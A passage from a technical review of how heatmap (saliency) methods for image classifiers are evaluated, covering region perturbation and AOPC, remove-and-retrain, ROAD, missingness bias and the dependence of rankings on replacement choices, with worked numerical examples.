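They compared gradient saliency, deconvolution and three variants of LRP, which differ in how they handle contributions that partly cancel. In the earlier example of a unit with relevance 8 and contributions of 3 and −1, LRP's basic rule gave the inputs 12 and −4. One alternative adds a constant, ε, to the size of the sum that the rule divides by. With ε = 0.01 the shares hardly change, but with ε = 100 they shrink to about 0.24 and −0.08. Units whose contributions add up to a small number then pass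 on very little, and the heatmap mostly reflects the strongly active ones. The other alternative distributes relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β that add up to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs receive 16 and −8.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second, well above the random order. Gradient saliency came last. It did better than the random order on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but worse than the random order on SUN397.

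Gradient saliency scored low partly because it measures the effect of tiny changes, while region perturbation makes large changes in random directions. Samek et al. use the example of a photograph of a motor scooter on a street. The empty road can have a large gradient because adding something that looks like a scooter there would raise the score, but the road is poor evidence that the photograph already shows a scooter. A method that often ranks such areas first could do worse than chance. The test therefore shows that gradient saliency is a poor guide to which regions would lower the prediction score most if perturbed, but it doesn't measure whether the gradients themselves are accurate.

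Samek and colleagues also suggested that the SUN397 results could be explained by the network not having been trained on that collection. Its slopes might therefore be unreliable there, and LRP and deconvolution rely less on them. This is plausible because the same network gave better results on MIT Places, but they ran no experiment to rule out other differences between the collections.

All the methods beat random order by a wider margin on ImageNet than on the two scene collections. In a cluttered scene, nearly every region contains some evidence, so a random order also removes useful regions. A small lead over random order can therefore result from cluttered images as well as from a poor heatmap.

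For the journal version, Samek et al. repeated the test with squares 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels wide. LRP stayed in first place at every size, and a new variant with ε = 1 did best of all. Deconvolution, however, beat gradient saliency only with squares 9 or 19 pixels wide. They attributed this to the many patterns in the deconvolution pictures that look like the network's filters. The filters are up to 11 pixels wide, and a square of about that size destroys a whole pattern, while a smaller one only disturbs it. Larger squares also cover more of the image, about 70% for 100 squares 19 pixels wide, compared with about 0.2% for 100 single pixels. The second and third places in the original result thus depended on the square size the testers chose.

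Other researchers soon adopted the procedure. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) applied it, again with 9-pixel squares, to several newer heatmap methods on VGG-16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet. The random order did worst. The test is still used, with some changes. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces a heatmap method for a recent type of image network, uses 1,000 images and replaces pixels with the mean color, then checks the result with blurred pixels. It removes pixels both from the top of the ranking and from the bottom. It also ranks pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so pixels that count strongly against the class are removed early, whereas Samek and colleagues' ranking would leave them until last.

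### File size as a second measure

Samek and colleagues also wanted heatmaps to be simple, marking the relevant parts of an image and nothing else. A picture with large uniform areas compresses well and a noisy one does not, so they saved every heatmap as an image file and compared the average sizes in kilobytes:

| Format and dataset | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, SUN397 | 183 | 166 | 154 |
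| PNG, ImageNet | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| PNG, MIT Places | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| JPEG, SUN397 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| JPEG, ImageNet | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| JPEG, MIT Places | 25 | 20 | 14 |

Ranking the methods by file size gives the same order as region perturbation, and a second measure of complexity, image entropy, also puts LRP first. But file size doesn't measure whether a heatmap is accurate. A blank heatmap would produce the smallest file, and the evenly colored 3 that Samek and colleagues rejected as an explanation would also compress well. The table measures how noisy the heatmaps look, which a viewer can already see. Samek and colleagues treated file size as an auxiliary measure, and it should not count as independent support for the AOPC ranking.

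### Can AOPC judge the network as well?

A badly trained network should have little structure for a heatmap to reveal. Samek and colleagues therefore asked whether AOPC could indicate how well a network performs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that AOPC rose along with classification performance over the course of training. Since AOPC needs no labels, they suggested it might help assess a network on unlabeled images, at least when comparing networks of the same design. They described the experiment as brief and left the question to future work.

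The correlation may have a simpler cause. If the output is a probability, an untrained network assigns about 0.1 to each of ten classes, so removing pixels in any order can lower that output by only about 0.1. If a trained network assigns 0.95 to its top class, removing pixels can lower that output by up to 0.95. AOPC could then rise during training even if the heatmaps became no more accurate.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that the problem goes beyond confidence. They describe two models that each add up four weighted features, which are either present or absent. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Because the models only add, the correct ranking of the features is known. Removing the features in that order lowers the output by an average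 of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, leaving out step 0, where the drop is always zero. Both rankings are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

They then tested language models, trying every possible order of removal on short texts to find the highest and lowest scores each model could get. On the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible result for the first and poor for the second. As a remedy they propose rescaling each score by the possible range:

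normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the example with two additive models, the possible scores run from 0.5 to 0.75 for the first and from 0.35 to 0.9 for the second. A score of 0.7 is 80% of the way up the first model's range but 64% of the way up the second's. Long inputs have too many possible orders to try them all, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step.

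Their experiments used text, but the arithmetic applies equally to images. It weakens the CIFAR-10 result, which compares one network at different stages of training. It also weakens Samek and colleagues' remark that the ImageNet heatmaps were of higher quality than those for scenes, because that comparison involves different networks and images. It does not undermine the ranking of LRP, deconvolution and gradient saliency on any one dataset, because those methods were tested on the same network and images.

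### What the score added to visual judgment

Unlike visual inspection, region perturbation does not require anyone to decide whether a heatmap looks sensible, and it covers thousands of images instead of a few examples. Removing regions in random order also shows what a ranking with no information would achieve. The gradient saliency maps for both scene collections looked close to random to Samek and colleagues, but the maps scored above random order for MIT Places and below it for SUN397.

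People still chose the size and number of the squares, what to put in them, and which networks and images to use. The five people who wrote the 2015 preprint had a stake in the outcome, because they also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, the method that scored best.

Samek and colleagues replied to this concern in the paper. Region perturbation assumes that a good heatmap ranks regions by their relevance to the classification, an assumption unrelated to LRP's principle that the pixel scores must add up to the output. They argued that the setup even put LRP at a slight disadvantage. LRP was originally a method for classifiers with two possible answers, where an output of zero means complete uncertainty, but the networks in the test chose among many classes. They also kept the LRP settings from the earlier paper without tuning them, and used networks that other people had trained.

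The first part of the reply is correct. AOPC depends only on the order of the squares, so a method gains nothing from scores that add up correctly. But region perturbation still fits the purpose of LRP better than that of gradient saliency, because it destroys evidence and measures the resulting drop in the class score. Samek et al. also tested several variants of LRP. For the journal version, they dropped the one with ε = 0.01, which had done much worse than ε = 100, and added ε = 1. That is reasonable when exploring a method, but less so when comparing it with methods that had no such setting to adjust.

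Samek and colleagues also showed the heatmaps for the first eight images of each dataset, a choice that avoids cherry-picking, and noted that the scores were "in line with the subjective impressions". They had introduced the score because visual impressions are unreliable, so this agreement is weak support for it. If people prefer clean heatmaps for reasons unrelated to accuracy, a score that matches their impressions could have the same bias.

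### Heatmaps that barely depend on the last layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that several variants of LRP produce heatmaps that barely depend on a network's last layers, which turn features into class scores. For one photograph, the variant with α = 1 and β = 0 gave nearly the same VGG-16 heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

The cause is repeated averaging. With α = 1 and β = 0, each unit passes its relevance down in positive shares only. Suppose every layer has two units. The left unit sends 60% of its relevance to the left unit below and 40% to the right one, and the right unit does the reverse. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is almost the same, at 0.496 to 0.504.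 Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such steps converge like this under fairly general conditions, so the upper layers affect little except the heatmap's overall scale. Negative shares can prevent this only if they are strong enough.

To measure the effect, they started the backward pass from random values instead of a class score and checked whether different starts led to the same pattern. They used 200 images, five random starts for each, and three networks: VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50, and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the patterns using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two patterns differ only in scale. Most of the methods that modify the backward pass reached at least 0.99.

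The finding does not apply to every form of LRP. Sixt and colleagues write β with the opposite sign, but their rules match those of Samek and colleagues as follows:

| Method | Influence of the last layers | Used in the 2015 comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | Clear | Nearly the same as ε = 0.01 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | Very little | No |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | Very little | Yes |
| LRP, α = 5, β = −4 | Little on ResNet-50, more on VGG-16 | No |
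| LRP, basic rule in the upper layers and α, β rule in the convolutional layers | On VGG-16, changes the strength of whole areas but not their details; little on ResNet-50 | No |
| Deconvolution | Very little | Yes |

In networks made only of weighted sums, rectification and max pooling, LRP's basic rule gives the same heatmap as multiplying the gradient by the input, which explains why it does respond to the last layers. DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method of comparing each activation with its value for a reference image, also passed. The LRP variant with ε = 100 scored much better in region perturbation than the variant that nearly matches the basic rule, but the results don't show how far it depends on the last layers.

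At least one LRP variant and the runner-up, deconvolution, scored well in 2015 although their heatmaps contain little information about how the network reached its classification. They could do so because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A heatmap that marks wherever the lower layers respond strongly will tend to mark that object, and destroying the object lowers the output for the predicted class, whatever that class is. Sixt and colleagues similarly explain that the problem went unnoticed for so long because common test images contain a single class of object, so nobody sees that the heatmap would be the same for another class.

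A random order is too weak a control to reveal this, because it depends on neither the image nor the network. Ranking the squares by edge strength, or by the heatmap for another class on the same photograph, would be a stricter comparison. If the other class's heatmap lowered the output for the predicted class just as fast, a high AOPC would show that the method finds the object, but not that it explains the classification.

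LRP's developers answered such criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They compared region perturbation with Adebayo and colleagues' test of heatmaps on networks with random weights, using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. For region perturbation, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with a blurred copy. The two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on the random-weights test but clearly beat gradient saliency and integrated gradients in region perturbation.

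Binder and colleagues faulted the randomization test on two grounds. First, a heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy pictures don't resemble each other, so gradient saliency, which is noisy, can also benefit. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves part of the network's behavior intact. Regions to which the lower layers do not respond remain irrelevant, and strongly active regions are likely to keep a large influence, so an accurate heatmap should stay partly the same. They concluded that the test can show whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

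The argument about noise is a good reason not to prefer whichever heatmap changes most, but it does not explain the cat and the spaniel, because there the network is intact and only the class differs. The success of guided backpropagation is also hard to take as evidence for region perturbation, because Nie, Zhang and Patel had shown that guided backpropagation largely reproduces the input image. Binder and colleagues accept that region perturbation is "not a perfect criterion". The measurements depend on how the regions are altered, and each alteration moves the image further from anything the network was trained to classify.

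## Does the score fall because evidence is gone or because the image looks strange?

Samek and colleagues tested networks trained on ordinary photographs, not on images with squares of random colors. When replacing a square lowers the output, the square may have contained something the prediction depended on, or the new pixels may have disturbed the network, which can happen even if the square showed only empty sky. Researchers call the difference between altered test images and training images distribution shift. AOPC, the average drop in output as squares are replaced in ranked order, does not separate these two causes, and neither does an occlusion map made with a grey square.

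### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to eliminate the effect of strangeness by training new networks on damaged images. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and use it to compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the dataset's mean color. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
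3. For each percentage, train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmap.

They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and three datasets: ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They tested 18 heatmap methods and trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and percentage. As controls, they ranked pixels randomly and with an edge detector.

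With 90% of the pixels replaced in random order, the retrained networks classified 63.53% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on intact images. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained enough information for most classifications. Without retraining, the original network classified only 0.5% of the damaged images correctly. Retraining recovered all but 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

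### A dataset with four useful features

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset for which they knew the correct ranking. Each example consists of 16 numbers:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here z, η and ε are drawn at random for each example, and the lists a and d are fixed. The label depends only on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features depend on z.

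"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports an experiment with a linear model in which features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone and fell only when useful features were removed.

Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence for retraining, but the formula suggests another reading. All the features share the noise η, so a model can use the "useless" ones to cancel noise in the useful ones. In a smaller example, the features are A = z + η, B = z + 2η and C = η, each with a little extra noise. C contains nothing about z, but A − C gives z, and a linear model fitted to all three features relies on that difference. If a tester replaces C with its mean, zero, the model is left with z +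 η and makes mistakes. A retrained model can use 2A − B, which also gives z, and loses little accuracy. Retraining correctly shows that the task doesn't require C, but the first model did depend on C, so a heatmap meant to explain that model should mark C as important.

### Basic heatmaps and random order

The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, where lower is better. The last two methods each compute 15 heatmaps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

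| Order of removal | 10% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, from gradients | 69.35 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 69.24 | 10.41 |

With 90% of pixels removed, the three basic methods (gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random order on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues concluded that these methods were no better than a random guess, although guided backpropagation slightly beat random order on every dataset when only 10% of pixels were removed.

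The results also depend on how they ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient came last, while Simonyan and colleagues' gradient saliency ignores the sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same ranking as ignoring the sign, the basic methods did slightly better than random order.

### Does equal damage cancel out?

The gap between 63.53% and 0.5% shows that the size of a drop doesn't measure how much evidence disappeared. AOPC may still rank heatmaps correctly, because the comparison removes the same number of squares for every heatmap. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which tests rankings of a language model's internal weights by deleting them, explicitly argues that two removals of equal size share any generic damage, so subtracting one result from the other cancels it. For example, if strangeness adds 0.05 to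 the AOPC of both a heatmap and the random order, the difference between them stays the same.

The subtraction works only if replacing equal areas distorts the image equally. Three adjacent squares in a row have an outline eight square-sides long, while the outlines of three separate squares total twelve. Filling the separate squares with a flat color therefore creates more false edges. Samek and colleagues used random colors, which fill each square with false detail and probably make the outline matter less.

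The test also can't separate good rankings from bad ones if the strangeness of the images alone pushes accuracy close to zero, because accuracy then has little room to fall. Samek and colleagues probably avoided this problem on ImageNet, where they replaced at most 15.7% of each image in the main test and every method clearly beat the random order. The 0.5% figure comes from much more heavily damaged images.

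### Retraining tests a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose a network identifies a species of bird by its beak, although the wings would work equally well. An accurate heatmap marks the beak. When the beaks are removed from every image, a new network learns to use the wings. Its accuracy hardly changes, so the accurate heatmap gets a poor score.

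Hooker and colleagues recommended testing several percentages, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. But an accurate heatmap won't necessarily rank the wings next if the original network ignored them. They acknowledged this problem for simple models that use only some of their inputs, where a random order can appear to beat the best possible ranking. They argued that deep networks avoid it because they allow every input to contribute.

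Redundancy can also hide differences between heatmaps. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) describe two classes that differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. One heatmap ranks the larger difference first and the other ranks it second. A retrained network can tell the classes apart until both pixels are gone, so both heatmaps get the same score. Their alternative, GOAR, shifts the whole image step by step against the heatmap's pattern and uses a generative model to keep the result looking natural, but it still retrains the network.

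### When the hole reveals the class

A network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the tester paints over the left side in some images and the right side in others. A network retrained on the painted images can then classify them perfectly from the position of the painted area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

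Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, then looked for the same problem in CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the removal masks alone, which are black-and-white pictures showing which pixels a heatmap had selected. For one method, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

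Their analysis separates what the pixels reveal from what the mask reveals. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. C is the class, M the mask, and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The third term can offset the second, but only if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When a single color replaced all the removed pixels, a small network identified them almost without error. The third term is then close to zero, and the mask's information raises the accuracy.

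Random order is an unfair control in ROAR because a heatmap's mask may reveal a lot about the class, while a random mask reveals nothing. A heatmap can therefore score worse than random order because it finds the object. Rong and colleagues ran the mask-only test on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how much of Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet result is due to this effect.

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors plus a little noise. Each direct neighbor has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbor 1/12. If neighboring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. They then ranked eight heatmap methods with and without retraining. With the mean color as the replacement, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.09 when they removed the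 least relevant first. With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and named the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

The agreement is good evidence that the filling reduces distribution shift, since letting the network adapt no longer changes the ranking much. But both versions use the same masks and would share any bias from the masks' shape. Rong and colleagues noted that a mask and an image that both depend on the class must share some information. Some recent papers make a stronger claim and treat the problem as solved. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD to counter the leak, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) asserts that its filling removes both the leak and the distribution shift.

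### Blurred heatmaps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) blurred heatmaps before using them to rank pixels. The blur uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about how the network decides. Yet in 81 comparisons (three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal percentages), blurring improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times.

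This result alone doesn't prove that the tests are wrong. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information, but the average is a better estimate of the temperature than a single reading. Blurring might improve a noisy heatmap in the same way.

A simpler experiment, with no heatmaps at all, is more convincing. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues erased either scattered random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, and retrained the network each time:

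| Area erased | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbors still show what was there, while removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Neither effect depends on the network, so a method can improve its score by selecting pixels that lie close together. This may explain part of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad's large lead. Hooker and colleagues noticed that those two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. It also weakens the argument that equal removals cancel out, because equal areas can contain very different amounts of evidence. Using squares, as Samek and colleagues did, limits the effect but doesn't eliminate it, because the squares may be clustered for one heatmap and scattered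 for another.

Song and colleagues also use a two-pixel image to prove that a map can contain no information about the network and still get a better score. The label equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect ROAR score, because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label. The map would get the same score if the network being explained had mistakenly relied on the second pixel. ROAR locates the information about the label in the dataset, which matches what the network uses only if the network has learned to use it.

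### Leaving patches out instead of painting over them

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) directly observed how strange-looking images affect predictions. When they blacked out a random half of each ImageNet photograph in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. A grid of black squares looks something like a crossword, so the network was apparently responding to the added pattern. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

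A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so testers must replace any pixels they remove. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that includes its position. It combines these lists through a mechanism called attention, which accepts any number of them, so testers can leave patches out entirely. When Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer similar in size to the ResNet, it usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Some of this stability comes from the transformer itself, because blacking out patches also disturbed it less than it disturbed the ResNet, though leaving patches out disturbed it even less.

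Jain and colleagues then tested heatmaps from LIME on both networks. LIME removes random sets of patches and fits a linear model to the changes in output. They removed the top-ranked patches according to four rankings: the network's own LIME map, the map of a second network of the same design, the map of the other type of network, and a random order. On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own map changed them clearly the fastest, and the random order had little effect.

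The ResNet result shows how the defense of AOPC can fail in practice. The damage common to all the rankings was so large that no difference between them remained. Poor LIME maps may also have contributed, since LIME relies on the same blacked-out images. Retraining the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random fixed the problem, and its own map then performed best. Similar retraining barely changed the transformer's results, so testers can examine the original transformer instead of a retrained substitute. This doesn't help with the convolutional networks for which researchers developed the early heatmaps.

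### Later attempts to separate the causes

Networks trained on random masks also can't learn to infer the class from the shape of the masked area. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (*F-Fidelity*, 2024) fine-tune the existing network on randomly masked images, once for all heatmap methods. They then remove random portions of the highly ranked pixels, never more than was masked during fine-tuning.

To check the test, they mixed increasing amounts of noise into a heatmap, so they knew the correct order of the resulting maps. The table shows how well each test recovered that order for Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer. I set the signs so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

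| Dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

Plain removal almost reversed the order on one dataset and was almost perfect on the other. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures of plain removal to distribution shift and those of ROAR mainly to the leaking mask. However, adding noise to a coarse heatmap also scatters the pixels it selects, so the maps in the series differ in shape as well as in quality. F-Fidelity also tests a modified network. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by training a language model on masked text first and then explaining and testing that same model, but this requires control over the training.

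In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measure the two causes separately without changing the network. They measure strangeness by how far an altered image lies from the nearest training image in the network's internal features, and lost information by how far the class scores fall. In a test much like AOPC, about 80% of the score came from steps at which the images were still close to the training images. In the opposite test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the top-ranked pixels, about 80% came from strange images. This supports removing only a small part of each image, as Samek and colleagues did. But the two measures overlap, because strangeness can also lower the class scores and would then be counted as lost information.

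Painting over patches can also distort a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer classified as "tumor" until they blacked out irrelevant patches. The answer then changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They corrected the scores without retraining the network by replacing the list of class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions for damaged scans matched those for intact ones as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the overall bias toward one class. However, the fitting also pushes the prediction toward "tumor" when the missing patches include the tumor, so the correction can hide a real loss of evidence.

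*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates new content for the removed parts of a video and, as a control, deletes the same number of parts at random. Deleting the same number of parts doesn't ensure that they form the same shape, as Song and colleagues' rectangles show. Moving a heatmap's own mask to another part of the image would match both number and shape. Even then, the two altered images might not be equally strange. A black patch across a bird may disturb a network more than the same patch in an empty sky, whether or not the network needed the part it covers.

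## Does the ranking of heatmaps hold when the replacement, the order or the images change?

Distortion in the scores would matter less if it left the ranking of the heatmap methods unchanged, because someone choosing between two methods only needs to know which is more accurate. But if one method scores better when pixels are replaced with grey and the other scores better when they are replaced with random colors, the ranking depends on the choice of replacement, which has nothing to do with either method.

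Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this on a small convolutional network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared four heatmap methods: gradient saliency; gradient times input, which is equivalent to a form of LRP in this network; deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP whose scores are never negative; and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. They used an edge detector and 100 random orders as controls.

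They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, one at a time, with either the dataset's mean color or random colors. They did this once with the most relevant pixels first and once with the least relevant first, and computed AOPC over all 10,000 test images. When the least relevant pixels go first, a low AOPC is good, because replacing unimportant pixels should hardly affect the output.

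When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best under the mean color and DeepSHAP did best under random colors. Gradient saliency tied with deep Taylor decomposition under the mean color but beat it under random colors. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, both replacements gave the same ranking, but it was the opposite of the ranking from the other order. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

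The edge detector contains no information about the network, so its success means that a ranking can agree across replacements and still be wrong.

### Why the order of removal matters

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes for the reversal. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even color. Replacing these areas with the mean color removes little information the network could use, so both methods look good when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. They look bad when the most relevant pixels are replaced first because setting the pixels along an edge to the mean color changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge visible. Random colors destroy edges more thoroughly, and both methods scored better with them.

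The other cause involves negative scores, which mark evidence against the class in gradient times input and DeepSHAP. A tester who starts from the bottom of the ranking removes that evidence first, which should raise the output. However, the network was more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, so the output for these could hardly rise, while damage from the replacement could still lower it. Both methods did worse than random order overall, but better than random order on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%. Their poor overall results were therefore partly due to the network's high confidence.

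### Do individual images agree on the ranking?

An average over 10,000 images can be very precise even if the best method varies from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this variation with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that psychologists and others use to check whether several raters judge the same items alike. Here each image plays the part of a rater, and the items are the heatmap methods:

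α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and an alpha of 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose we compare two methods, A and B, and A scores higher on 90% of the images. The ranking then differs between two randomly chosen images with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the rankings were random, it would differ half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64, just under the 0.65 below which researchers often consider ratings unreliable. If A scores higher on only 55% of the images, alpha falls to 0.01, although with 10,000 images there would be no doubt that A scores higher more often than B.

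The table gives alpha after 100 replaced pixels. For the last row, Tomsett and colleagues replaced 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time, restoring each before replacing the next. They then correlated the changes in output with the heatmap's scores. The average correlation was close to zero for every method.

| Test | Mean color | Mean color, without edge detector | Random colors | Random colors, without edge detector |
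|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even the highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images in that test. For the four heatmap methods alone, the highest value is 0.37. The method with the best average therefore does not reliably produce the best heatmap for a particular photograph.

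Alpha measures agreement between images, not between replacements. To compare the replacements, Tomsett and colleagues correlated each image's score under the mean color with its score under random colors. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, the correlations for the four methods were fairly high, from 0.58 to 0.77.

They also correlated the scores for the two orders of removal, and got values from 0.16 to 0.77. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are, so a positive correlation means that heatmaps that do well in one order tend to do badly in the other. This happens because part of each score reflects how easily the network's prediction for an image is disturbed. If the prediction is fragile, the AOPC will be high whichever pixels are removed first. The results for frogs fit this explanation, since their heatmaps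 generally scored better than those of other classes with the most relevant pixels first and worse with the least relevant first.

Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and presented their results to illustrate that such tests can be inconsistent, not to prove that they always are.

### A model with two pixels

The choice of replacement can change the ranking even for a model that only multiplies and adds. Suppose the output is

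f = 1·x₁ + 3·x₂

and the image has the pixel values x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 1, so the output is 12. Gradient saliency scores the pixels by their weights, 1 and 3, and ranks the second pixel first. Gradient times input scores them by their contributions, 9 and 3, and ranks the first pixel first. Both heatmaps describe the model correctly. A tester can either replace each pixel with zero or disturb it by a fixed amount, here by subtracting 1:

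| Change to each pixel | Outputs, gradient times input order | AOPC | Outputs, gradient saliency order | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 12, 3, 0 | 7 | 12, 9, 0 | 5 |
| Subtract 1 | 12, 11, 8 | 1.67 | 12, 9, 8 | 2.33 |

Replacing with zero makes gradient times input the better method, and subtracting a fixed amount makes gradient saliency the better one.

Picard and colleagues proved a general version for linear models with any number of pixels. When the replacement is zero, no order is better than the one given by gradient times input. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method that averages the network's output over many random masks, also give this order in a linear model. With d pixels, the one removed at step i is missing from d − i + 1 of the d altered images, so the total output is smallest when the pixels with the largest contributions are removed first.

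They also state that gradient saliency gives the best order when testers add random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels, but this has the wrong sign. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. In the two-pixel model, changing the second pixel first gives average outputs of 12, 13.5 and 14, while changing the first pixel first gives 12, 12.5 and 14. Gradient saliency's order therefore makes the output rise fastest, which is the worst result in a test that measures how fast the output falls. The statement would be correct if the test measured the size of the change, or if testers subtracted the noise. The broader conclusion, that the best method depends on the replacement, still holds.

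The linear model doesn't explain everything that Tomsett and colleagues found. They replaced pixels with random colors instead of adding noise to them. In a linear model, replacing pixels with random colors that average to the mean color lowers the output by the same amount, on average, as replacing them with the mean color itself. DeepSHAP's lead under random colors must therefore come mostly from something nonlinear, such as the network's response to false edges.

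### Deletion and insertion

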